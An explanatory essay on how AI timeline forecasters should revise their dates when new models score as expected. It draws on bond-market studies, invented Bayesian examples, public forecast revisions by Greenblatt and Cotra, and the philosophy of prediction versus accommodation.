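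He also separates belief from action. People who already agree about a danger often find it easier to organise just after a dramatic event, because each knows the others are paying attention. A campaigner might reasonably choose the week of a big model release to press for regulation, even if the release has not changed her forecast.

### What bond prices show

The same principle applies to share prices, which in theory respond only to surprises. If everybody expects a company to announce a profit of a billion dollars, the share price already reflects that profit and should barely move when the announcement comes.

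In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for such responses to AI in the US government bond market. Long-term interest rates depend partly on how much investors want to save. If investors came to believe that AI would make them much richer or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and rates should rise. Greater uncertainty about the future should make them save more and push rates down.

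The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covered models released in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Andrews and Farboodi measured how the bonds' yields, or annual returns, changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, and repeated this with 15 days on either side. Many of these windows overlapped, so they used a regression to divide each day's change among nearby releases. To see whether chance could explain the results, they compared them with results for 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates.

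Yields fell around releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders get to test models early. After a correction for the number of bonds examined, random dates would produce a change this extreme about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one.

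Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how the median forecast date for general AI moved on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first group, and yields did not change significantly around the second.

This looks like a market reacting to good surprises, but it doesn't test whether investors ignore expected gains. The Metaculus dates show how forecasts moved around the time of a release, not what investors or the developer had predicted, so a model that exactly matched its developer's prediction could be in either group.

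The pattern also fits the theory poorly. If investors' expectations were sound, good and bad surprises should roughly balance over many releases, and yields should fall around some and rise around others. Yields fell on average, and did not rise around the apparently disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, about human-level AI by 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17. But that would mean investors were pleasantly surprised repeatedly for three years, which they could not have expected if they were following the rule.

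The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In the study's simplest economic model, each release lowered expected annual growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points, which adds up to almost 1.5 points over the 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that this seems surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. One is that the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy people, who save more of their money, which pushes rates down.

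Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, casts more doubt on the result. He added models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models, as in the original study, but they rose by about as much around releases of open ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. His sample was different and ended earlier, so this doesn't refute the split between the 17 and the 13, but it makes that split a weak basis for claims about how investors treat AI news.

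### Why a median can slip on schedule

Conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities and averages. It does not apply to medians, which are what most people quote.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does. The chance that it arrives is about 47% by the end of 2032 and about 52% by the end of 2033, so her median is in 2033. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the same calculation starts a year later, and her median moves to 2034. She was 90% sure that 2027 would pass without it, and each further year without it will move her median another year later.

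She hasn't broken the rule. Her probability of arrival by the end of 2033 was 52%. It has a 10% chance of rising to 100% during 2027 and a 90% chance of dropping to 47%, which averages 52%. The expected waiting time also averages out. It starts at ten years, counting the year of arrival, and has a 10% chance of becoming one year and a 90% chance of becoming eleven years in total.

A median can move back faster than this. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which the chance of building AGI is the same every year but unknown. Each year without AGI is some evidence that the chance is low, so the median moves back by more than a year.

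The same thing can happen with an ordinary forecast. The invented forecast in this report's first table had its median at the end of 2030 and gave a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. If 2027 passes without the milestone and nothing else changes, the forecaster has to spread that 10% over the remaining dates. Her chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to about 44%. If she spreads the probability for 2031 to 2035 evenly, her median moves about 15 months later, to early 2032, even though she had thought it 90% likely that the milestone wouldn't arrive by the end of 2027.

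So a forecaster may see exactly the capability gains she expected and still push her median back because the milestone has not arrived. Critics are often too quick to call this a failed prediction. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander compares a theory that each new delivery of weapons to Ukraine carries a 2% risk of nuclear escalation with a theory that there is no risk. If the two start out equally likely, three deliveries without escalation lower the probability of the first from 50% to 48.5%. A forecaster who gave a milestone a small chance each year should likewise lose only a little credibility for each year without it.

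Tracking the probability for a fixed date is safer than tracking the median, especially when a forecast is very wide. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives the example of Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but its middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Even for a fixed event, a forecaster can know which way the probability is likely to move. Carlsmith imagines a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign halfway will tell them so. Most likely they will pass no sign and their estimate will rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive. The rule allows them to expect that two-point rise, but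 a jump to 50% would need some other reason.

A long run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove bad reasoning either. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson's *Learning about the Long Run* (2024) studied professional forecasts of interest rates and official US forecasts of economic growth, whose errors looked predictable in hindsight. It showed that forecasters who follow Bayes' rule could make such errors while still learning how the economy works. People who forecast AI progress have had far less data to learn from.

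### Whether the forecaster really expected it

The argument also assumes that the forecaster held her expectation before the result came in. After a model does well, people can easily feel they always knew it would, but a 90% probability made up afterwards doesn't limit how much the result should change a forecast.

Yudkowsky's essay describes Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretended to be good. Someone who saw only one trial wouldn't notice that the opposite evidence would have led to the same verdict. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance. An AI forecaster makes the same mistake if she treats every strong model as support for her early dates and every weak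 one as a temporary delay.

Even honest forecasters seldom have a complete set of probabilities in their heads, and Carlsmith warns against treating people as though they did. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato will make up a tiny number, and may make up a very different one a moment later without having learned anything. Many estimates about AI are firmer than that, but a forecaster may still never have worked out what a given score would imply for the dates she forecasts. When the score prompts her to do so, she may be right to move those dates a long way, though she could have done that thinking earlier.

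She can test herself by asking what she would have done if the model had missed its predicted score. If she would have pushed her dates back, she can't also say that the success was no news. The success should raise her probability of an early arrival, if only slightly.

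## The view that a confirmed expectation should still move a forecast

People who think the second forecaster in the opening example was right to move from 2032 to 2030 accept conservation of expected evidence. They point out that hardly anyone is certain of a prediction about AI, or has therefore fully counted a gain before it arrives. Until the company finished its model, the training run might have failed, or the whole field might have begun to slow down. Once the score is in, the forecaster can give those possibilities less weight and the remaining ones more.

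The same reasoning can also push dates later, even when the result is the one that the forecaster thought most likely.

### Two possible speeds

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI progress is either fast or slow, and gives fast progress a 60% chance. If progress is fast, she gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it is slow, she gives it 10%. Her forecast is therefore 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are all invented.)

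A developer about to release a model thinks there is a 60% chance that progress is fast and a 40% chance that it is slow. She gives the model a 90% chance of being on trend if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. The overall chance of an on-trend model is therefore 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%, so she would probably say she expects one.

The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 30%, which is 3. If the model is on trend, her odds on fast progress rise from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%. She then recalculates her forecast for the milestone with the new weights.

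| Result | Chance beforehand | Probability of fast progress afterwards | Forecast for the milestone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 66% | 82% | 43% |
| Below trend | 34% | 18% | 17% |

The weighted average of the two possible forecasts is 0.66 × 42.7% + 0.34 × 17.1%, which is still 34%. She can raise her forecast by nine points after a result she expected and still follow the rule, because she would have cut it by 17 points after a miss.

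The rise depends on the gap between the 90% and the 30%. Suppose a colleague also gives an on-trend model a 66% chance, but thinks that chance is the same whether progress is fast or slow. The colleague's forecast should stay at 34%. The two were equally confident of the same score, and they can disagree about whether it matters without either making an arithmetic mistake.

Much of the dispute over expected gains is probably about how closely benchmark scores track deeper progress. Someone who doubts the scores might think that a company could keep its results on trend for a year or two by training hard on similar tasks, even if deeper progress had stalled. On that view, an on-trend score can't rule out a slowdown.

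Each further confirmation matters less. If the chances stay the same for each new model, a second on-trend result raises the forecast from 43% to 47%, and a third raises it to 49%. It can't pass 50%, the chance she would give the milestone if she were certain that progress is fast. After several confirmed predictions, she is almost as sure of the trend as someone who never doubted it, so the next one barely changes her forecast.

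### When the most likely result pushes dates later

With only two speeds, good news always means an earlier date. Many forecasters also think that progress might accelerate, and this changes the answer.

| Pace over the next year | Chance | Chance of the milestone by the end of 2028 at that pace | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 30% | 80% | 24 points |
| Continuation | 50% | 30% | 15 points |
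| Slowdown | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| Total | 100% | | 40% |

Progress is most likely to continue at the same pace, but if the forecaster learns that it did, her forecast falls from 40% to 30%. An acceleration would raise it to 80%, and a slowdown would lower it to 5%. The average of these three forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is her original 40%.

The forecast falls because the possibility of acceleration had raised it more than the possibility of slowdown had lowered it. Acceleration had a 30% chance and would have made the milestone 50 percentage points more likely than continuation would, so it added 15 points to her forecast. Slowdown had a 20% chance and would have made the milestone 25 points less likely, so it subtracted 5. When she learns that neither happened, her forecast falls by the difference of 10 points.

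Another forecaster might agree about what each pace would mean but give acceleration only a 5% chance, continuation 60% and slowdown 35%. His forecast starts at about 24%, and the same news raises it to 30%. The news moves his dates earlier and the first forecaster's later, so that both end up at 30%.

The direction of the update can also depend on the date being forecast. Suppose the first forecaster thinks the chance of the milestone by the end of 2035 is 90% with acceleration, 70% with continuation and 20% with a slowdown. Learning that progress continued raises her overall forecast for that date from 66% to 70%, even though it makes her less confident of a very early arrival. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether a year of ordinary data should narrow a forecast in this way. The AI Futures Project replied that uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise,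 especially if the year's evidence pointed to later dates.

A single model's score is rarely enough to establish how fast the field is progressing. If an on-trend score has a 20% chance of occurring under acceleration, 80% under continuation and 30% under a slowdown, observing one lowers the 40% forecast of a slowdown only to about 33%. Lowering it to 30% would require other evidence.

### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

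Ryan Greenblatt's August 2025 post for Redwood Research contains both kinds of reasoning. The very fast progress he had thought plausible depended on companies greatly scaling up reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) and getting much larger training runs to work well. By August they had done a good deal of both, without a very large jump in ability.

Greenblatt estimated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Over a year, the 2025 rate would multiply the time horizon by about 6.5 and the historical rate by about 3.3. But he noted that the data also fitted a single jump when OpenAI released its model o3, followed by progress closer to the historical rate. He guessed that the doubling time over the next two years would be about 170 days.

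His probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, which follows the three-outcome pattern. Most of the ways this could happen so early had depended on the acceleration that didn't occur. At a doubling time of 170 days, AI would take about four years to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He gave only about a 25% chance that it would do so by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling time of 96 days. Even if it did, he thought fully automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps 3 to 18 months after that.

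The same evidence also made it less likely that progress would level off soon after GPT-4. He used this two-speed argument as a reason to raise his figure for the start of 2033, but he still cut that figure from 50% to 45%.

His four numbers also imply that the chance of arrival between the start of 2029 and the start of 2033 rose from 25% to 30%, and that the chance of a later arrival or none rose from 50% to 55%. He therefore split the ten points he took from the early dates evenly between these two outcomes.

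A reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's site (2025) that his revision came mostly from the year as a whole and that the launch had only prompted him to write it up. That is plausible. Shortly before the launch, he had predicted a time horizon of about 2 hours 45 minutes for GPT-5 and called more than six hours plausible but unlikely. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, close enough to his prediction that the launch itself gave him little reason to change his forecast. But the year's results had ruled out much of what he thought possible in January.

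Daniel Kokotajlo reacted similarly that November, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored close to METR's trend. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* quotes him as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario and that his timelines were now "a bit longer still".

An expected result can also bring forecast dates forward if a forecaster's slow scenarios are more extreme than the fast ones. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt roughly doubled his probability for the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. One reason was that time horizons on easy-to-check software engineering (SWE) tasks had begun to grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. This happened somewhat earlier than his median guess, but he added in a footnote that his timelines would have shortened even if it had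 happened exactly at his median, because slow outcomes on many different factors had been making them much longer.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone is 3 years away if superexponential growth starts early, 5 years away if it starts at the middle date and 15 years away if it starts late. She gives these cases chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, so her average forecast is 7 years. If growth speeds up at the middle date, as she thought most likely, the average falls to 5 years. Her median stays at 5 years, but the chance of arrival within 6 years rises from 75% to 100%.

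### Whether an expected result is like a coin landing heads

In one online discussion of AI timelines, a participant argued that if a new model is better than the last one and someone's timeline doesn't get shorter, either the old timeline or the new one was probably inaccurate. He compared AI progress to tossing a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Each toss stands for a new model, and heads means the model followed the scaling laws, the regular relationship between compute and performance. The chance of three heads in a row is 51.2% before the first toss and rises to 64% if that toss lands heads.

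His arithmetic is correct. The forecast has an 80% chance of rising to 64% and a 20% chance of dropping to zero, which averages 51.2%. It also shows that an expected success can raise the forecast by almost 13 points without providing any new information about the coin. The second toss still has an 80% chance of heads, and the forecast rises only because the run now requires two more heads instead of three.

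Another participant replied that a coin has only two outcomes, whereas a model can be worse than expected, as expected or better than expected. Heads is the better of the coin's two outcomes, so it can only raise a forecast. An "as expected" result lies between two others, and the three-outcome example shows that it can raise or lower a forecast.

The coin comparison fits the view that the milestone requires several more successes in a row and that no outcome could have been better than a success, but it fits poorly for someone like Greenblatt, who at the start of 2025 had hoped or feared that the next step might bring as much progress as two successes.

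The original poster replied by restating his argument more formally. If a forecast stays the same after a new model, he wrote, either the forecaster had left no room for uncertainty or the result happened to be one that leaves the forecast unchanged. He thought the second would take extraordinary luck, especially several times running, but it takes less than he supposed. Although a forecast will rarely stay exactly the same, the possibilities of acceleration and slowdown often roughly cancel, and a forecaster who was 95% sure of a result can't change the forecast much when it arrives. People also usually round their forecasts to the nearest year or five percentage points, which hides small changes.

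He had also begun with a model that was better than the last one, which is a very easy standard to meet. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that a model can beat its predecessor and still fall well short of the trend. A shortfall like that should usually move a forecaster's dates later.

### Many small changes in one direction

If expected results can move a forecast, a forecaster might make the same kind of change year after year, which critics find suspicious. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a slightly better reasoner spends their life watching other people move slowly and predictably toward views the reasoner reached in one jump years earlier. The advice that follows is to notice the trend in one's own beliefs and "just update all the way".

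*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues that this advice often misreads conservation of expected evidence. In its example, someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless a researcher finds a way to make AI safe, which could happen at any time. Each month without a solution leaves less time to find one, so the person's probability of catastrophe rises slightly. If a researcher found a solution, that probability would fall sharply. The many small rises balance the small chance of this large fall.

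Expected gains can also move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress will stall in the next five years, with a 10% chance for each year. The milestone will arrive if progress stays on trend for all five years, but not if it stalls.

| Years on trend so far | Forecast for the milestone | Chance of hitting the wall in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
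| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 63% | 13% |
| 3 | 71% | 14% |
| 4 | 83% | 17% |
| 5 | 100% | – |

Every year she thinks progress will probably stay on trend. If it does, she raises her forecast, and she might do so five times without ever being surprised. She shouldn't go straight to 100% after the third rise, because she still gives the wall a 29% chance of appearing in the last two years, and if it does, her forecast will fall to zero.

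One reader of the post described a similar history. He had once given a 30% chance that the trend in language models would stop. His median for advanced AI moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, partly because GPT-2 and then GPT-3 stayed on the trend. His last big update came with Minerva, a language model for mathematics, because he had been treating mathematics as a possible barrier. He later decided that he had been right mostly because of luck and curiosity.

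The Minerva step also fits an exception in *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*. When a forecast depends on one specific obstacle and that obstacle is overcome, the forecaster should make the full update at once. If she updates only a little and then finds a new obstacle to replace the first, she is probably defending her old conclusion.

Lewis makes a more general case for gradual change. He imagines giving Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning the 2022 French presidential election, several months before the vote. If 60% is a sound judgement, the next piece of news is more likely to favour Macron than not. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, while bad news, which is more surprising, might lower it to 54%. These figures satisfy the rule if good news is twice as likely as bad news. So a forecast above 50% will tend to rise in small steps, with occasional larger drops, until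 the election settles it.

Lewis also explains why people who jump ahead of everyone else often look wiser than they are. Suppose a well-informed crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, a bolder forecaster gives each a 99% chance, and nine of them happen. On those nine questions, the crowd slowly moves towards the bolder forecaster. But the crowd still has the better Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error in which lower is better. It scores 0.180 and the bolder forecaster scores 0.196, because the extra confidence adds more error on the one miss than it removes on the other nine questions.

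### When a run of changes does show an error

The clearest sign of a mistake is that a forecaster would lower her probability too little after a miss. Suppose she raises her probability by 3 points after every on-trend model, and thinks each one has a 90% chance of being on trend. For her expected change to be zero, as the rule requires, she must be ready to cut her probability by 27 points after a miss. If she would cut it by only 3, she can expect to gain 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 2.4 points, from each release. She should add those points today, so the advice to update all the way is sound for her.

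Jumping ahead can also be wrong when the forecaster has already moved too far. A comment on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes someone who hears one person after another announce that they now believe a claim. If they all rely on the same evidence, a listener who treats each announcement as new evidence will overshoot and should reverse part of the change. The same problem arises with benchmarks that measure nearly the same skill. Suppose the forecaster in the two-speed example sees one model stay on trend on three such benchmarks. If she counts them as three separate results, her forecast rises from 34% to 49%, when it should rise only to about 43%.

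Outside observers usually can't see what a forecaster would have done after a miss, so they have to judge by how her forecasts move over time. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* calculates the expected movement in a simple case. If a probability starts at 50% and is equally likely to move up or down one point at each step, it takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, and a long run in one direction is rare. Lawrence, a critic, replied that evidence may not arrive like that. If a disaster has a 50% chance of happening at some random time in the next ten years, a week without it lowers the forecast by only about a tenth of a point, and nearly every change is downward. Both agreed that some sensible models produce frequent one-point changes and others don't.

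*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a statistical test that works for either kind of path. The test measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for a probability of 50% and zero for certainty. If someone follows Bayes' rule and eventually learns the answer, the movement must on average equal the initial uncertainty.

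The forecaster who feared a wall started at 50%, so her expected movement is 0.25. If progress stays on trend for all five years, her total movement is only about 0.06, because squaring makes small steps count for little. If progress hits a wall, the total is between 0.25 and 0.72, depending on the year it happens. The average of these totals, weighted by probability, is exactly 0.25. The on-trend path is the most likely one, even though its movement is well below average.

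Augenblick and Rabin show that a single path of forecasts can prove bad reasoning if it is very jumpy, but never if it is smooth. For a forecast that starts at 50%, sound reasoning has at most a 5% chance of producing squared changes that total more than 5. Reaching that total would take 500 changes of ten points each. Detecting a forecaster who moves too little requires her record on many questions. The test also works only for probabilities. If someone publishes only the expected value of a quantity, any sequence could come from sound reasoning, because nobody can tell how uncertain the forecast was. The same may be true of someone who publishes only an expected arrival date.

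When they applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that the forecasts moved about 20% more, on average, than the gain in certainty justified. This is a reason not to assume that a forecaster who moves in small steps is being slow, though AI may be different, since few of its big questions have been settled. One reader of Lewis's essay still thought a steady drift was some evidence of sluggishness, perhaps twice as likely from a sluggish forecaster as from a sound one, but admitted making up the figure.

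Forecasts of scores are easier to check because the results are known within months. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reviewed her 14 January prediction. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She had raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and put a 20% chance on anything above about 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, she raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

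A well-calibrated forecaster will see a result in the top 20% of her forecast one time in five, so one such result doesn't show that her method is biased. Three in a row would suggest that it is, because that would happen less than 1% of the time if the results were independent. Greenblatt used the same reasoning in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations, but he allowed for some variation and didn't think this meant much by itself. He took it more seriously when Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again.

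Cotra's large miss on time horizons had a much smaller effect on her forecast for the full automation of AI research. In January she had given it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, she wrote, 10% felt about right again.

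## The view that outsiders should learn from what insiders expected

Some forecasters think outsiders are mistaken if they conclude that little has happened when a company's staff are unsurprised by their own new model. The lack of surprise suggests that the staff correctly predicted this step in AI development, and their view of how AI develops usually includes when later advances will arrive. Outsiders who doubted that view, including its dates, should now doubt it a little less.

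Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar argument in 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his advice to trust the trend lines because "they were right". He complained that sceptics kept saying deep learning (the method behind modern AI) would never do things that AI did soon afterwards. He extended the same lines a few more years and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible.

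### An insider and an outsider

Suppose an outsider takes two theories of AI progress seriously, the one that insiders hold and a slower one. The numbers are invented.

| | Insiders' theory | Slower theory |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's probability for the theory beforehand | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that the next model makes a certain gain | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of the milestone by the end of 2028 | 60% | 10% |
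| Outsider's probability for the theory after the gain | 67% | 33% |

Before the model comes out, the outsider's forecast for the milestone is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 30%. The gain is three times as likely if the insiders' theory is true than if it is false, so seeing it raises her odds on that theory from 2:3 to 2:1. Her forecast then rises to 0.67 × 60% + 0.33 × 10%, or about 43%. Without the gain, it would have fallen to about 14%.

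An insider who is certain of the first theory is right to keep his forecast for the milestone at 60% after the release, but the outsider is still right to change hers by 13 points.

The calculation assumes that the gain is evidence about the date only because it helps the outsider choose between the theories. This is why the insider's forecast doesn't change, and why the outsider's can't rise above 60%, however many such gains follow, unless she has some reason to think that the insiders are themselves too cautious.

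### When both sides predicted the gain

Now suppose the gain had a 90% chance under the slower theory too. Then the insiders and the people who expect later dates both correctly predicted the gain. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the outsider's odds stay at 2:3 and her forecast stays at 30%.

| Chance of the gain under the slower theory | Outsider's forecast after the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
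| 30% | 43% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 90% | 30% |

The insiders' figure is 90% in every row, so an outsider who knows only that they were right can't tell which row describes her situation. She also needs to know what their opponents predicted.

A comment in a 2022 online discussion of AI progress shows how easily people skip this step. The commenter wrote that the previous two years had gone about as people expected, and credited this forecast to staff at leading companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, who expected AGI roughly in the second half of the 2020s. The commenter relied on memory and gave no sources. The commenter later added that people with 30-year timelines, chiefly Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, had also predicted this progress, which removed most of the comment's force as an argument for early dates. Another participant doubted that the latest news counted against Cotra's dates.

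Those dates came from a report that estimated how much compute advanced AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing the success of scaling and the AI boom, but considers its central date, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. By November 2026 Cotra and Christiano were themselves warning of near-term danger. In hindsight the company staff's dates were better, but nobody could have learned that in 2022 from gains that both groups had predicted.

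People who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that advanced AI is decades away. Erdil differs from Eli Lifland largely in how much he thinks benchmarks show about progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI and others analysed the AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025 and found that forecasters who expected advanced AI early had done about as well as those who expected it late.

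An outsider learns most from a prediction that only one side makes. In his November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt asked Anthropic for predictions about 2026 that it expected to come true and he did not, so that he wouldn't have to wait until 2027 to find out who was right. He knew of none for early 2026, so he wrote a timeline on the company's behalf. He compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its length, so that it ended with powerful AI in March 2027.

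On that timeline, AI would be making research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026, and would usually complete engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of about 1.75 times by the end of the year. He wrote that if progress by June matched the faster timeline, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from about 6% to perhaps 15%, and would bring his median for the full automation of AI research forward to around mid-2029. He thought Anthropic should presumably become only somewhat more confident.

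Going from 6% to 15% multiplies the odds by about 2.8, close to the factor of 3 in the invented example. Greenblatt had also committed to moving his dates slightly later if 2026 went as he expected, and he thought that Anthropic should then admit its prediction was wrong.

### Why the prediction should come first

A company can explain almost any result after seeing it. Philosophers of science have argued for centuries about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for fitting one already known (accommodation). Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, names Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among those who thought prediction deserves more credit.

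The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Maher's best-known argument, which uses a coin. One person watches 99 flips, recites the results and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another writes down 100 results before anyone has flipped the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both people offer the same list, but most of us would trust only the second about the last flip.

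The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. It is much more likely that the second person has a reliable method, even if hardly anyone does. The correct guesses are evidence about the next flip only because they are evidence about the method. An outsider is in a similar position when a company publishes a prediction but keeps its reasons secret, since she can't examine the company's method but can check whether its predictions come true.

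Another philosopher, Eric Barnes, argues that when a credible person makes a prediction, the prediction itself suggests that they have good reasons for it. If it comes true, that supports those reasons. On this account, outsiders should partly adjust their forecasts when a company announces what it expects, and adjust them further when the model performs as predicted.

One or two correct predictions about AI are much weaker evidence than 99 correctly predicted coin flips, especially if the predictions were easy. In Marc Lange's version of Maher's example, the coin alternates between heads and tails. The person who watched the flips can predict the next one about as credibly as the person who wrote the list beforehand, because anyone can see the pattern. Similarly, a company that correctly predicts a public trend will continue for six months has shown little that outsiders couldn't have worked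 out. It earns more credit for correctly predicting a departure from the trend.

Lange also warns about theories whose parts are unrelated. If someone claims that the sun contains helium and that 17 is a prime number, proving the first claim doesn't support the second. An insider who says that scores will keep rising and that AGI will arrive in 2027 may also be making two unrelated claims. The scores support the date only if the reasons for expecting them are also reasons for expecting AGI in 2027. Cotra's report was right about scaling but wrong about when it would lead to AGI, so a correct prediction of one doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of the other.

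The opposing view is nearly as old. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mainly impressed the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it. That ground and the data together support the theory, whatever order they came in. A theory that was only a lucky guess gets no extra support from having been proposed before the data.

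Colin Howson uses an example to make the same point. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, counts the black ones and estimates the share of black tickets in the urn. The estimate fits the data because it was built from them, but the data still support it very well. METR's doubling times are estimates of this kind, so they can be good descriptions of past progress even if nobody predicted them. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that even Maher's account, properly analysed, reveals no scientifically significant way in which the order of hypothesis and data matters.

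Many defenders of prediction now claim only that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method, and several critics accept this. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober apply the idea to curve-fitting. A theorist who has all the data can overfit, adding adjustable parameters until a curve fits the random noise as well as the real pattern, which makes it worse at predicting new data. Someone who can see two competing curves can compare their fit and simplicity without asking who predicted what. If the curves are hidden, a successful prediction is a useful sign that the theorist did not overfit. Outsiders usually can't see a company's internal forecasting methods, so they have good reason to care whether it predicted a result, even if Keynes was right.

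There is also a case for trusting accommodation more than prediction. Finnur Dellsén points out that a scientist who has already made a prediction may be tempted to manipulate or invent data to confirm it. AI developers can help their predictions come true without cheating, because they train the models whose scores they predict. Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. When a company predicts a score and then works towards it, the result may reflect its determination more than its understanding of AI. A correct prediction of the score on a test that someone else wrote after training finished would be better evidence of that understanding.

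### What insiders know earlier

Insiders may also be bored on release day because they saw the results months earlier. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and releases it in June. Anyone at the company who was surprised by the scores would have been surprised in March. A researcher who says "we expected this" in June may mean that the company predicted the scores before training, or only that she had already seen them.

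An expectation supports the insiders' theory if they formed it before seeing the result. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after the training run began. An expectation formed after seeing the result isn't a prediction, but it still matters to outsiders, because the dates insiders forecast in June already reflect what they learned in March.

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic drew on interviews and the scores of unreleased models. According to thezvi, METR also had historical data on training efficiency, compute figures for many areas and forecasts of a future model's results. Anthropic withheld a few items even from METR.

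Zvi Mowshowitz thought someone looking only at the public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace of progress had not otherwise changed. That argument no longer worked once the unreleased internal models were included, and METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In a statement in ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most of the research happens inside the companies. Anthropic had begun the project with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

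Mowshowitz argues that outsiders should have reacted sooner, because people with access to the private data had been saying openly that timelines were short, and outsiders could have inferred from this what the data looked like. In a later post, he asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to contain.

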